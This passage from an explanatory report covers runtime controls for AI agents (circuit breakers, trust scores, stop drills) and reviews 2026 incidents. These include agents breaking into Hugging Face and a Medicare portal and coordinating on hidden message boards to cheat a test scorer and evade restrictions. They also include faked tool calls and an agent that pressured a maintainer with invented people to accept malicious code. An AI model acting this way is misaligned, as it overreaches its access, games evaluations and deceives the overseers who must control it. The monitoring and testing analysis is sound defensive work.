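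Wang and colleagues also treat drift as a risk factor, not a violation. In their example, a trading agent whose positions become unusual gets closer monitoring and a lower position limit until someone reviews it. A flag on the billing agent could similarly lower its refund cap from $100 to $20. Refunds of up to $20 would continue, so a false alarm would delay only larger ones.

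## Connecting the controls and testing them

A fingerprint can flag the billing agent, but another control has to lower its refund cap or stop it. Someone also has to find out which other agents share its authority or have read the same hostile email.

### From a flag to a stop

Suppose a planning agent sends work to ten billing agents, and at 09:14 billing agent 4 changes a customer's bank details for the first time. The controls could work together like this:

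1. The fingerprint software raises a flag that names the agent and the unusual action.
2. The harness holds any payment to the changed account and looks up the credential the agent used.
3. The delegation chain leads from that credential up to the planning agent and Alice. The issuer's log shows that billing agent 4 has also passed authority down to a currency agent.
4. The activity trace shows that a customer's email prompted the change, and which other agents have read that email.
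5. A reviewer confirms that nobody authorised the change. The gateway opens the breakers for billing agent 4 and the currency agent, and the issuer withdraws their credentials.

The other nine billing agents can continue if they haven't read the email. Without the delegation records, the shop might stop billing agent 4 and miss the currency agent, or stop everything to be safe. The chain attached to a payment shows only the agents above the one that acted, so the shop also needs a way to search its credentials by the agent that passed them on.

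In the Agent Governance Toolkit, the installer has to make the first connection by writing code that passes the fingerprint's alert to the incident detector or directly to the breaker. The detector in Microsoft's reliability draft has seven types of signal, including policy violations, cost anomalies and trust revocations, but none for a change in behaviour.

The detector also ignores repeated signals of the same type from the same source for ten minutes after it creates an incident. Suppose billing agent 4 breaks a rule at 09:14 and the resulting incident opens its breaker. If someone resets the breaker at 09:16 and the agent breaks a rule again at 09:18, the detector creates no new incident, so the breaker stays closed. The draft also requires the incident record to mark every automatic response as executed, which can be misleading, so an installer should check the breaker itself.

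### Matching the response to the evidence

A weak signal can justify a cheap response that is easy to reverse. For Alice's shop, the levels might be:

| Evidence | Response | When to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| One fingerprint flag | Log every call in full and have someone read the session | The reader finds nothing wrong |
| A flag on a large payment | Hold that payment | Someone has checked the order |
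| A flag plus a separate warning, such as unusual costs | Cut the refund cap from $100 to $20 and slow the agent down | A reviewer can explain both |
| Repeated payment failures | Block the payment tool | Trial calls succeed |
| A confirmed violation or stolen credential | Open the agent's breaker and withdraw its credentials, including those it passed on | Someone has fixed the cause and two people approve |
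| Several agents affected, or an agent still acting after a stop | Stop the whole workflow, shut down the containers and change the payment key | The same, and the shop has passed a new stop drill |

A rough calculation can help to set these levels. Let p be the probability that the agent is misbehaving, L the loss that a response would prevent and C the cost of the response. The response is worthwhile if:

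p × L > C

In the earlier example of a fingerprint with a 1% false-alarm rate, a flagged session had a 0.94% chance of being bad. If checking a held refund takes five minutes of staff time at $30 an hour, C is $2.50, and holding a refund is worthwhile if it is for more than about $266. If stopping the agent costs $100 in delayed work, a flag alone justifies a stop only when it would prevent a loss of more than about $10,600. If a reviewer then judges that there is a 50% chance the agent is misbehaving, that threshold falls to $200.

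The Toolkit's draft has four severity levels. At P1, the system pages someone and opens the breaker; at P2, it alerts the team and slows the agent down; at P3, it adds a log entry and a dashboard notice; and at P4, it only adds a log entry. A trust revocation is P1, while a cost anomaly or a rise in response times is P2. The detector groups signals that arrive from one source within five minutes and gives the group the level of its most serious signal, so unusual costs and slow responses together are still P2. An organisation that wants such a combination to rank higher needs its own rule.

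mosiddi describes another automatic restriction, which limits an agent's capabilities when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. The reliability draft has a stricter default target of 100% compliance, and this creates a problem. A 100% target leaves an error budget of zero, and the draft treats a budget as exhausted when consumption is greater than or equal to the budget. Taken literally, a new agent has exhausted its budget before doing anything. An installer can check for this by creating an agent with the default compliance target and reading its status before its first task.

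### Trust scores and idle agents

The Toolkit's trust score, which runs from 0 to 1,000, joins many signals in one number. In mosiddi's description, it places agents in four tiers, called rings after the privilege levels in computer processors:

| Ring | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 or more | Everything, including changing policies |
| 1 | 700 to 899 | Coordinate other agents and use more powerful tools |
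| 2 | 400 to 699 | Use ordinary tools within its scope |
| 3 | Below 400 | Read only, in isolation |

According to mosiddi, new agents start in Ring 3 and must earn promotion. But Microsoft's identity draft gives every new agent a score of 500, which belongs in Ring 2, so a new billing agent might be able to pay refunds immediately. An installer can check this by registering a new agent and having it try to send a one-cent test refund. The draft also lets the operator cap an agent's score, and a cap of 399 would keep a new agent in Ring 3 until someone raises the cap.

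By default, the score falls by 2 points per hour after the last positive signal, to a minimum of 100. The draft allows actions at 500 or more, issues warnings below 400 and revokes credentials below 300. It doesn't define what happens between 400 and 499, and a new agent waiting for its first task soon falls into that range.

| Time without a positive signal | Score from a start of 500 | Result |
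|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 498 | Below the line for allowing actions |
| 63 hours (6 p.m. Friday to 9 a.m. Monday) | 374 | Warning, and read-only access in Ring 3 |
| 100 hours | 300 | Still just above revocation |
| 111 hours (6 p.m. Thursday to 9 a.m. Tuesday) | 278 | Credential revoked |
| 200 hours or more | 100 | Minimum score |

A new billing agent that sits idle could lose its power to pay refunds over an ordinary weekend and its credential over a four-day one. Revoking the credential is a P1 signal, so in the longer case the Toolkit would page someone just after 10 p.m. on the Monday.

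mosiddi's reason for the decay is that trust requires "ongoing demonstration". An unused credential is a real risk, but an expiry date deals with it more directly. An agent that runs once every 30 days needs a decay rate below about 0.28 points an hour to stay above 300 between runs, or the operator can suspend the decay during planned breaks.

Busy agents have the opposite problem. Each positive signal adds 5 points by default, so a new agent needs only 80 signals to reach 900. If each of Alice's billing agents pays 100 refunds a day and every success counts as a positive signal, they could all reach the score for Ring 0 within a day. The reliability draft also mentions an "SRE Witness" requirement for Ring 0, but an agent needs only 40 signals to reach Ring 1. Twenty ordinary refunds would also cancel the largest single penalty, 100 points. A score ceiling of 699 would keep the billing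 agents in Ring 2 however many refunds they pay.

The score can also hide serious misconduct because good results in one area compensate for bad ones in another. Security and policy compliance each make up 25% of the score, output quality 20%, and resource efficiency and cooperation with other agents 15% each. If the total is simply the weighted average, an agent that gets zero for security and full marks for everything else scores 750, which is enough for Ring 1. A confirmed security violation should therefore open the breaker whatever the score.

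Two other defaults are worth testing. If the Toolkit can't look up a score, it returns 500, so an agent that has fallen to 150 could regain access to its tools during a database fault. When two agents verify each other, the reply also includes the responding agent's self-reported trust score. The draft's list of checks doesn't require comparing this number with the register. An installer can give a test agent a score of 200, have it report 900, and see whether another agent accepts it.

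### How one false alarm spreads

The Toolkit also lowers the scores of agents that have worked with a penalised one. The draft calculates each neighbour's loss as:

loss = severity × w × 0.3 × 100 × 0.5^d

Here w measures how much the agents have interacted and reaches its maximum after 100 interactions, and d is the distance between them. The penalty travels at most two steps. The draft doesn't make clear whether the first step counts as distance 0 or 1, which changes the losses by a factor of two.

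Suppose the shop treats every fingerprint flag as an event of severity 1, and a harmless new product line causes a false alarm on billing agent 4. All agents start at 500, and w is 1 throughout.

| Agent | Loss if the first step is distance 0 | Loss if the first step is distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Billing agent 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Planning agent | 30 | 15 |
| Each of the other nine billing agents | 15 | 7.5 |

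After one false alarm, all eleven agents score below 500, the minimum at which the draft allows their actions, although none has done anything wrong. In a busy shop they would recover quickly, since three positive signals make up for a 15-point loss.

A model update that causes a false alarm on all ten billing agents at once is more serious. Each billing agent loses 100 points for its own flag and 15 for each of the other nine, a total of 235, which leaves it at 265, below the revocation line. The planning agent loses 30 points ten times and falls to 200, so it also loses its credential, even though it was not flagged. If the first step counts as distance 1, the billing agents end at 332.5 and the planning agent at 350. They keep their credentials but drop to read-only access, so refunds still stop.

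There is some reason to spread suspicion, because a misled agent may have passed bad instructions to others. But the formula spreads it by how often agents have worked together, while the delegation chain and activity trace can show which agents share the authority or the email. Restricting those agents and setting the spread to zero is safer. If the shop keeps the spread, it should lower scores only after a reviewer confirms the flag. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the whole group by making one agent look suspicious.

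### Observation and injected faults

The settings above come from documents, and the installed software may behave differently. These five tests, run in order, check the connections between the controls. The pass marks are examples for a shop of Alice's size.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Run the controls for a month without letting them block anything | Every payment has a matching decision in the controls' log, and staff can keep up with the flags |
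| Inject faults | Every fault produces the response written down beforehand, in every trial |
| Stop a group of agents while they are working | The payment service accepts nothing more than two seconds after the command, and the records show every refund as paid, unpaid or unknown |
| Withdraw a credential | The payment service accepts nothing with it more than five seconds later |
| Reconstruct one refund from the logs | Someone outside the team correctly identifies the person, agents, permissions, input and result within 30 minutes |

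In observation mode, the harness records what each control would have done but lets the call through. Existing safeguards, such as the refund cap in the payment tool, stay on. At the end of the month, the shop compares the controls' log with the payment service's log. If there are 22,000 payments but only 21,960 decisions, 40 payments reached the service by a route the controls don't cover.

The simulated breaker needs to reset itself after each trip. Otherwise, one false trip on the first day would make every later call look like a refusal. A month of 22 working days without a false trip is encouraging, but the true rate could still be about one every seven working days. Observation also can't show how the agents react to a refusal, because they never receive one.

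Fault injection fills that gap. It means deliberately causing failures or attacks to see how the system responds, and engineers also call it chaos testing. The reliability draft defines twelve types of fault, from added delays to identity spoofing. Alice's shop should use a dummy payment service and write down the expected results first:

| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Every payment fails | The breaker opens on the fifth failure, and no sixth call reaches the service |
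| Payments time out | The harness records "outcome unknown", and nobody gets paid twice |
| A customer's email contains hostile instructions | The agent pays only refunds on the approved list |
| Someone lowers an agent's trust score to 250 | The issuer withdraws its credential and its breaker opens |
| One agent claims to be another | The payment service refuses the request |
| The planning and billing agents wait for each other | A time limit ends the run and alerts someone |

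The number of trials matters most for the hostile email, because a language model may resist its instructions once and follow them the next time. Twenty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 15%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure.

The Toolkit's own pass mark is a poor fit for these tests. An agent passes if its success rate during the experiment is at least 90% of its normal rate, so if 99% of refunds normally succeed, the pass mark is 89.1%. When every payment fails, the success rate is zero, and the agent fails the test even if the breaker correctly stops it. An agent that obeys a hostile email and pays a fraudster may complete all its tasks and pass.

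The default experiment also affects all of the agent's traffic for up to 30 minutes and has no conditions for stopping early. If an operator adds one, the default comparison ends the experiment when a measurement is at or below its threshold. This works for a success rate, but with an error rate and a threshold of 5%, it would end the experiment while errors were low and let it continue when they rose above 5%. Conditions based on error rates or spending need the opposite comparison, `gte`.

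### Stop drills and withdrawn credentials

Stopping one agent in a test is weak evidence that a team can stop twelve that are passing work to each other. The drill should therefore start with the planning agent, ten billing agents and the currency agent all working on the dummy payment service. The person who would be on duty in a real emergency gives the stop command. The team then checks the payment service's log for payments made after the command and waits ten minutes to see whether any agent restarts or hands its work to a substitute.

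The two-second limit comes from the amount the shop is prepared to lose. If ten billing agents each send one $50 refund a second, the shop pays out $500 a second, so a maximum loss of $1,000 allows two seconds. The shop should also practise stopping only billing agent 4 and confirm that the other nine keep working, because staff may hesitate to stop anything if a partial stop doesn't work.

The team can't stop an agent it doesn't know about. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends inventorying all agents, dividing them into small groups and giving each its own identity, so that the company can revoke access. Before the drill, the shop should compare its inventory with the credentials recently used to make payments. The article also raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT has authority to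 stop an agent embedded in business software. The shop should settle this in writing and name a deputy for nights and holidays.

To test a withdrawal, the team has billing agent 4 send a one-cent refund to a test account every second, then withdraws the agent's credential. The result is the time between the withdrawal in the issuer's log and the last refund in the payment service's log. The two systems' clocks need to agree, since a three-second difference could make a failed test look like a pass.

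The best time to withdraw the credential is just after the issuer creates it. If the tester withdraws it 4 seconds before it expires, a payment service that checks only expiry will pass the test. The team should then repeat the test with the planning agent's credential and time how long the billing agents continue.

Recovery rules can undo a successful withdrawal. In the Toolkit, an entry on the revocation list can have an end date, after which the agent is no longer listed. The draft requires an explicit override to reactivate an agent suspended for security reasons, but it identifies these suspensions by the word "security" in the recorded reason. If staff write "hijacked by a customer's email" instead, the agent can be reactivated without an override. The team should include both cases in the test.

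### Reconstructing a refund from the logs

For the last test, someone who didn't build the system picks a refund from the payment service's log and tries to explain it without asking the team or the agents. They should repeat this with a refused refund and with one that went through several agents, because those records are more likely to be incomplete.

The Toolkit can connect the traces of several agents and replay them in order. It can do this automatically only if each handover records the next agent's trace identifier in a field called `delegated_trace_id`. If the planning agent's harness leaves out this field, someone has to connect the traces by hand.

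Privacy protection can also remove the record of who made a request. Before saving a trace, the Toolkit replaces every email address with `[EMAIL_REDACTED]`. If the shop identifies its staff by email address, investigators can no longer tell from the trace whether Alice or a colleague requested the refund. Using an internal staff number instead avoids this, if investigators can look up whose it is.

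The tester should then use the billing agent's own credential to try to change the amount of a refund saved in the log, and the system should reject the change. If the agent can edit the log, a reconstruction can match the log and still be wrong about what happened.

### Measuring the delay

The Toolkit's speed figures come from Microsoft itself, and the company's identity draft sets a target of 200 milliseconds for an identity check, rather than 5 to 50. Even at 200 milliseconds, a fresh check for each of 1,000 refunds a day would add only 200 seconds of waiting in total.

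An agent that doesn't answer causes a much longer delay, because the default time limit is 30 seconds. If the billing agent needs a fresh check for each of forty refunds and every check times out, clearing the backlog takes 20 minutes longer. The shop can measure the delay by sending 1,000 dummy refunds with the controls on and another 1,000 with them off. It should compare the slowest 1% as well as the averages, then repeat the test with one agent unresponsive.

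### What governments ask for

On 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, it and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on AI agents. The document, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends versions of most of the controls described here:

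- Monitoring software should compare agents with rules or behavioural baselines and trigger alerts or pauses.
- Unexpected behaviour should automatically restrict an agent's permissions and reduce its trust level.
- Agents should not start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.
- Agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.
- Operators should test their plans for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent.
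- Agents should have no write access to logs.

The guidance sets no thresholds or pass marks, so a vendor can claim to follow it even if its circuit breaker takes an hour to stop an agent. Buyers should ask for the results of a stop drill rather than rely on that claim.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Small refunds to the original card might qualify, but changing a customer's bank details probably wouldn't. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. But agreement between Alice's ten billing agents would be weak evidence, because they all use the same model and could make the same mistake.

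A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require covered companies to be able to stop an AI system from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, such as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people. Incidents during structured testing would not be covered.

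The bill also includes a graded response, from slowing a system down or disabling one capability to suspending the whole system, shutting it down or moving its work to a backup. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents slowing a system down as a required capability, but the bill's text lists it among the measures that the department must consider when it writes the rules.

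The bill would not cover Alice's shop. It applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, and only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. A separate bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, was introduced on 15 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. It would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents and could affect ordinary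 businesses more directly.

The Kill Switch Act could still affect Alice's shop if the government ordered its model provider to shut down. The provider would have to notify users as far as practicable, but the bill does not guarantee advance warning. The shop can prepare by repeating its stop drill with the model unavailable and checking that refunds move to staff or a backup model. The backup model needs its own behavioural baseline before a shutdown.

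## What the incidents of 2026 show about the controls

In 2026, AI agents attacked outside systems during several organisations' tests. Those organisations later published timelines of who noticed the attacks, when, and how they responded. The timelines aren't direct tests of circuit breakers, delegation-chain tracking or behavioural fingerprints, so any claim about what these controls would have done is an inference from the order of events.

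The tests also differed from ordinary use because the testers had left out some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says in its August technical report that the harness and system prompt its customers use could reduce its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is a good reason to put instructions in the prompt, even though nothing enforces them. But about 700 agents joined the largest attack, so a hundredfold reduction might still leave seven agents attacking.

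The known cases are a selected sample, because somebody had to notice and disclose each one. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. In an earlier case, OpenAI agents used a dormant German-language wiki to swap tips on avoiding the company's restrictions. According to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*, two independent researchers found two months of this activity, which OpenAI's own monitoring had missed. A company with weak monitoring may have fewer incidents to report, so the number of disclosures is a poor guide to whose agents behave best.

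### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. On 8 July, OpenAI began a round of it with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

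Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts. However, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

There were several such warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on them. The main alerts and sightings were:

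- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** The service that supplied the agents with software packages had failed under heavy use. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, so they took it offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
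- **19 July:** At 12:03 UTC, the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

The last alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July.

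None of OpenAI's alerts stopped the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that activity against Hugging Face had dropped by the morning of 12 July because many runs had ended and the agents had found little to help them trick the scorer.

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. A circuit breaker triggered automatically by the alert could probably have prevented this, since the agents read the secrets more than two hours after the alert.

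### What monitoring one agent at a time would have missed

The 70,000 messages and files average about 58 per agent over five days. A per-agent limit would have to be very tight to catch that, but the total was easy to notice. The agents needed the package service only to download software, so the normal number of writes should have been close to zero. More than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages within hours of the first one, so a breaker counting writes across all agents could have tripped on the first evening.

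An interaction graph could also have detected the contact between agents. OpenAI meant them to have none, so any link between two of them was a warning. The first message on the rebuilt service came about 60 hours before Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal data. But a graph that learned its baseline from the previous 30 days might have missed the change, because agents had already exchanged messages through the service in June. A written rule against contact between these agents doesn't have this problem.

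Comparing each agent with its peers would have worked badly. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, so an agent that refused would have been the outlier.

A delegation chain would have shown little of the coordination. One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and other agents passed the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. But the coordinator assigned tasks without delegating authority, so each agent's chain would have led directly to the test that launched it. An activity trace could have shown the coordinator's influence if it recorded every message each agent read.

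Credentials would have obscured the record further. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package service, so it couldn't show which agent had written a note. At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that real users had accidentally made public. A delegation record there would have named those users, even though they hadn't authorised any of the agents' actions.

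The agents' transcripts were not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained faked tool calls, although the faking was small in scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different records, but the faked calls are another reason to base behavioural fingerprints on logs recorded outside the agent.

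A breaker that trips when an agent stops making progress might have stopped many agents before they found the board. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal tests. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to take part. However, OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do with a lot of time, and a progress limit would have cut some of those attempts short. Removing the impossible tasks would have interfered less with that measurement.

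Responders knew about the message board on 27 June and let the run continue, so better detection alone might not have prevented the attack. If contact between agents had automatically tripped a circuit breaker, as policy violations do by default in the Agent Governance Toolkit, OpenAI could have stopped the run two weeks before the breach. A similar rule for network scans would have caused many false alarms, because scanning is a normal part of a hacking test.

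### The AI Security Institute's test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

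On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

That hour doesn't include the time before the alert. The agents' misconduct began on 25 July, so it had gone on for up to three days by then. AISI says its general monitoring found the traffic afterwards and that nothing was monitoring the test as it ran.

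AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did on 19 July, possibly because its alert was easier to interpret. Tor traffic has few innocent explanations in this setting, while an unusual identity-related call could have many causes. The people who ran AISI's test could also read the transcript immediately.

A failure counter would probably have missed most of this conduct, since opening an account or posting a message counts as a successful call. A detector that flags first uses could have caught the agent's first new account on GitHub, where the project's code was stored. But an agent with open internet access does many things for the first time, so such a detector could produce many flags. A gateway that allowed downloads and held anything the agent tried to post would have been simpler. AISI says it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

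A delegation chain wouldn't have helped the maintainer, because the invented people had no chain leading back to AISI and GitHub doesn't require one for an ordinary account. One agent left messages and reusable accounts that later agents found, so the 10 runs weren't independent, and an activity trace could have connected them.

Misconduct occurred in about one run in twelve in this test, often enough that flags could have justified automatic stops. At that rate, nearly nine in ten flags from the earlier example's fingerprint (95% detection, 1% false alarms) would be correct.

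### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the slowest of those with a detailed timeline. On 18 June UTC (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from a health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

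Information Age's timeline, which draws on emails and text messages released on 23 November, runs as follows in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal at around 4 to 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI has recorded the breach after reviewing billions of old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
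| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |

The timeline shows no alert or intervention on the day of the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

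A circuit breaker that counts failures would probably not have tripped, because the agent failed at one site and then succeeded at another. A more useful warning was that the agent responded to a refusal by looking for similar data elsewhere. Software could flag that pattern, but it might also flag honest researchers who try another website when they can't open the first.

The portal couldn't have checked a delegation chain, because the agent got in without an account or password and so had no credential that could carry the chain. OpenAI could have enforced the limit on its own side. Research into medical spending requires reading public pages, so a gateway there could have refused any request that did more than that.

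A behavioural fingerprint might have flagged the breach immediately. According to OpenAI's email, the agent created a small test file on the government's server. An agent whose job is to read and summarise has no reason to do this, so the action would have been new compared with a baseline for that job, though not with one shared with coding agents, which routinely create files.

OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the breach before it told anyone in Australia, and no detector could have shortened that last part of the delay. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to notify people even with partial information. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune.

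### Tests that reached the internet by mistake

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest of these evaluations dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, at least three months later. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

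A similar mistake at the testing company Irregular shows a limit of all three controls. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test that was meant to run offline. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, which the model attacked.

Nothing would have tripped a circuit breaker, because the agent's calls worked. The agent also had permission to attack a target with that name, and hacking was its normal behaviour. The safeguard that could have helped was a network block on everything outside the test. Before starting a test, a team can check that the block works by having ordinary code on the test machine try to reach a harmless outside address.

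### How long each response took

| Incident | First signal | From misconduct to signal | From signal to stop | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | Network scan, 27 June | About a day | 8 days | The service failed and OpenAI took it offline |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own investigation, disclosed 16 July | At most 5 days | Unclear | Many runs ended, and Hugging Face replaced some stolen credentials |
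| OpenAI's own systems | Unusual identity-related calls, 19 July | Up to 10 days | 5.5 hours | Responders ended the ExploitGym runs |
| AISI's test runs | Data leaving through Tor, 28 July | Up to 3 days | Within 1 hour | Staff ended all runs and isolated the machines |
| Medicare portal | Review of old runs, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | No live run to stop | No reported intervention |

None of the first signals was a count of failed calls. The closest thing to one was the later outage of OpenAI's package service. A breaker on that service could have tripped on 4 July, but it would have shown only that the service was overloaded, not that agents had taken control of it.

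### What the laboratories say they changed

OpenAI began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work for very long periods. Its users told it to post some results only to Slack, but it also posted them publicly on GitHub. In other cases, each step looked acceptable, but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

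OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. If the agent seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The monitor combines a detector with a circuit breaker, and it can pause a session even if no call has failed.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct and that everything they missed was low severity, but it gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the agent had permission to end, which did no damage only because it timed out. A stricter reviewer might have rated that serious. OpenAI also says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions,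 but it doesn't say how many there were.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran in research tests, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover all such tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes extending this monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Lightweight detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more capable automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

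The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, since staff should now stop the activity when they are unsure. But the whole process can take an hour, and the Medicare agent may have needed less time than that. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

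OpenAI says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, since the agents were openly discussing how to cheat by then. However, OpenAI judged this with hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check the claims in its report. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes of an incident.

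OpenAI also took longer to stop the models than first appeared. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but it later found another version with little traffic and shut that down on 29 July. It is now building tools that can find and stop tests by task, agent or type of work.

AISI says it is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and that staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task that way.

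OpenAI is still reviewing agent tests back to November 2025 for older cases, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.
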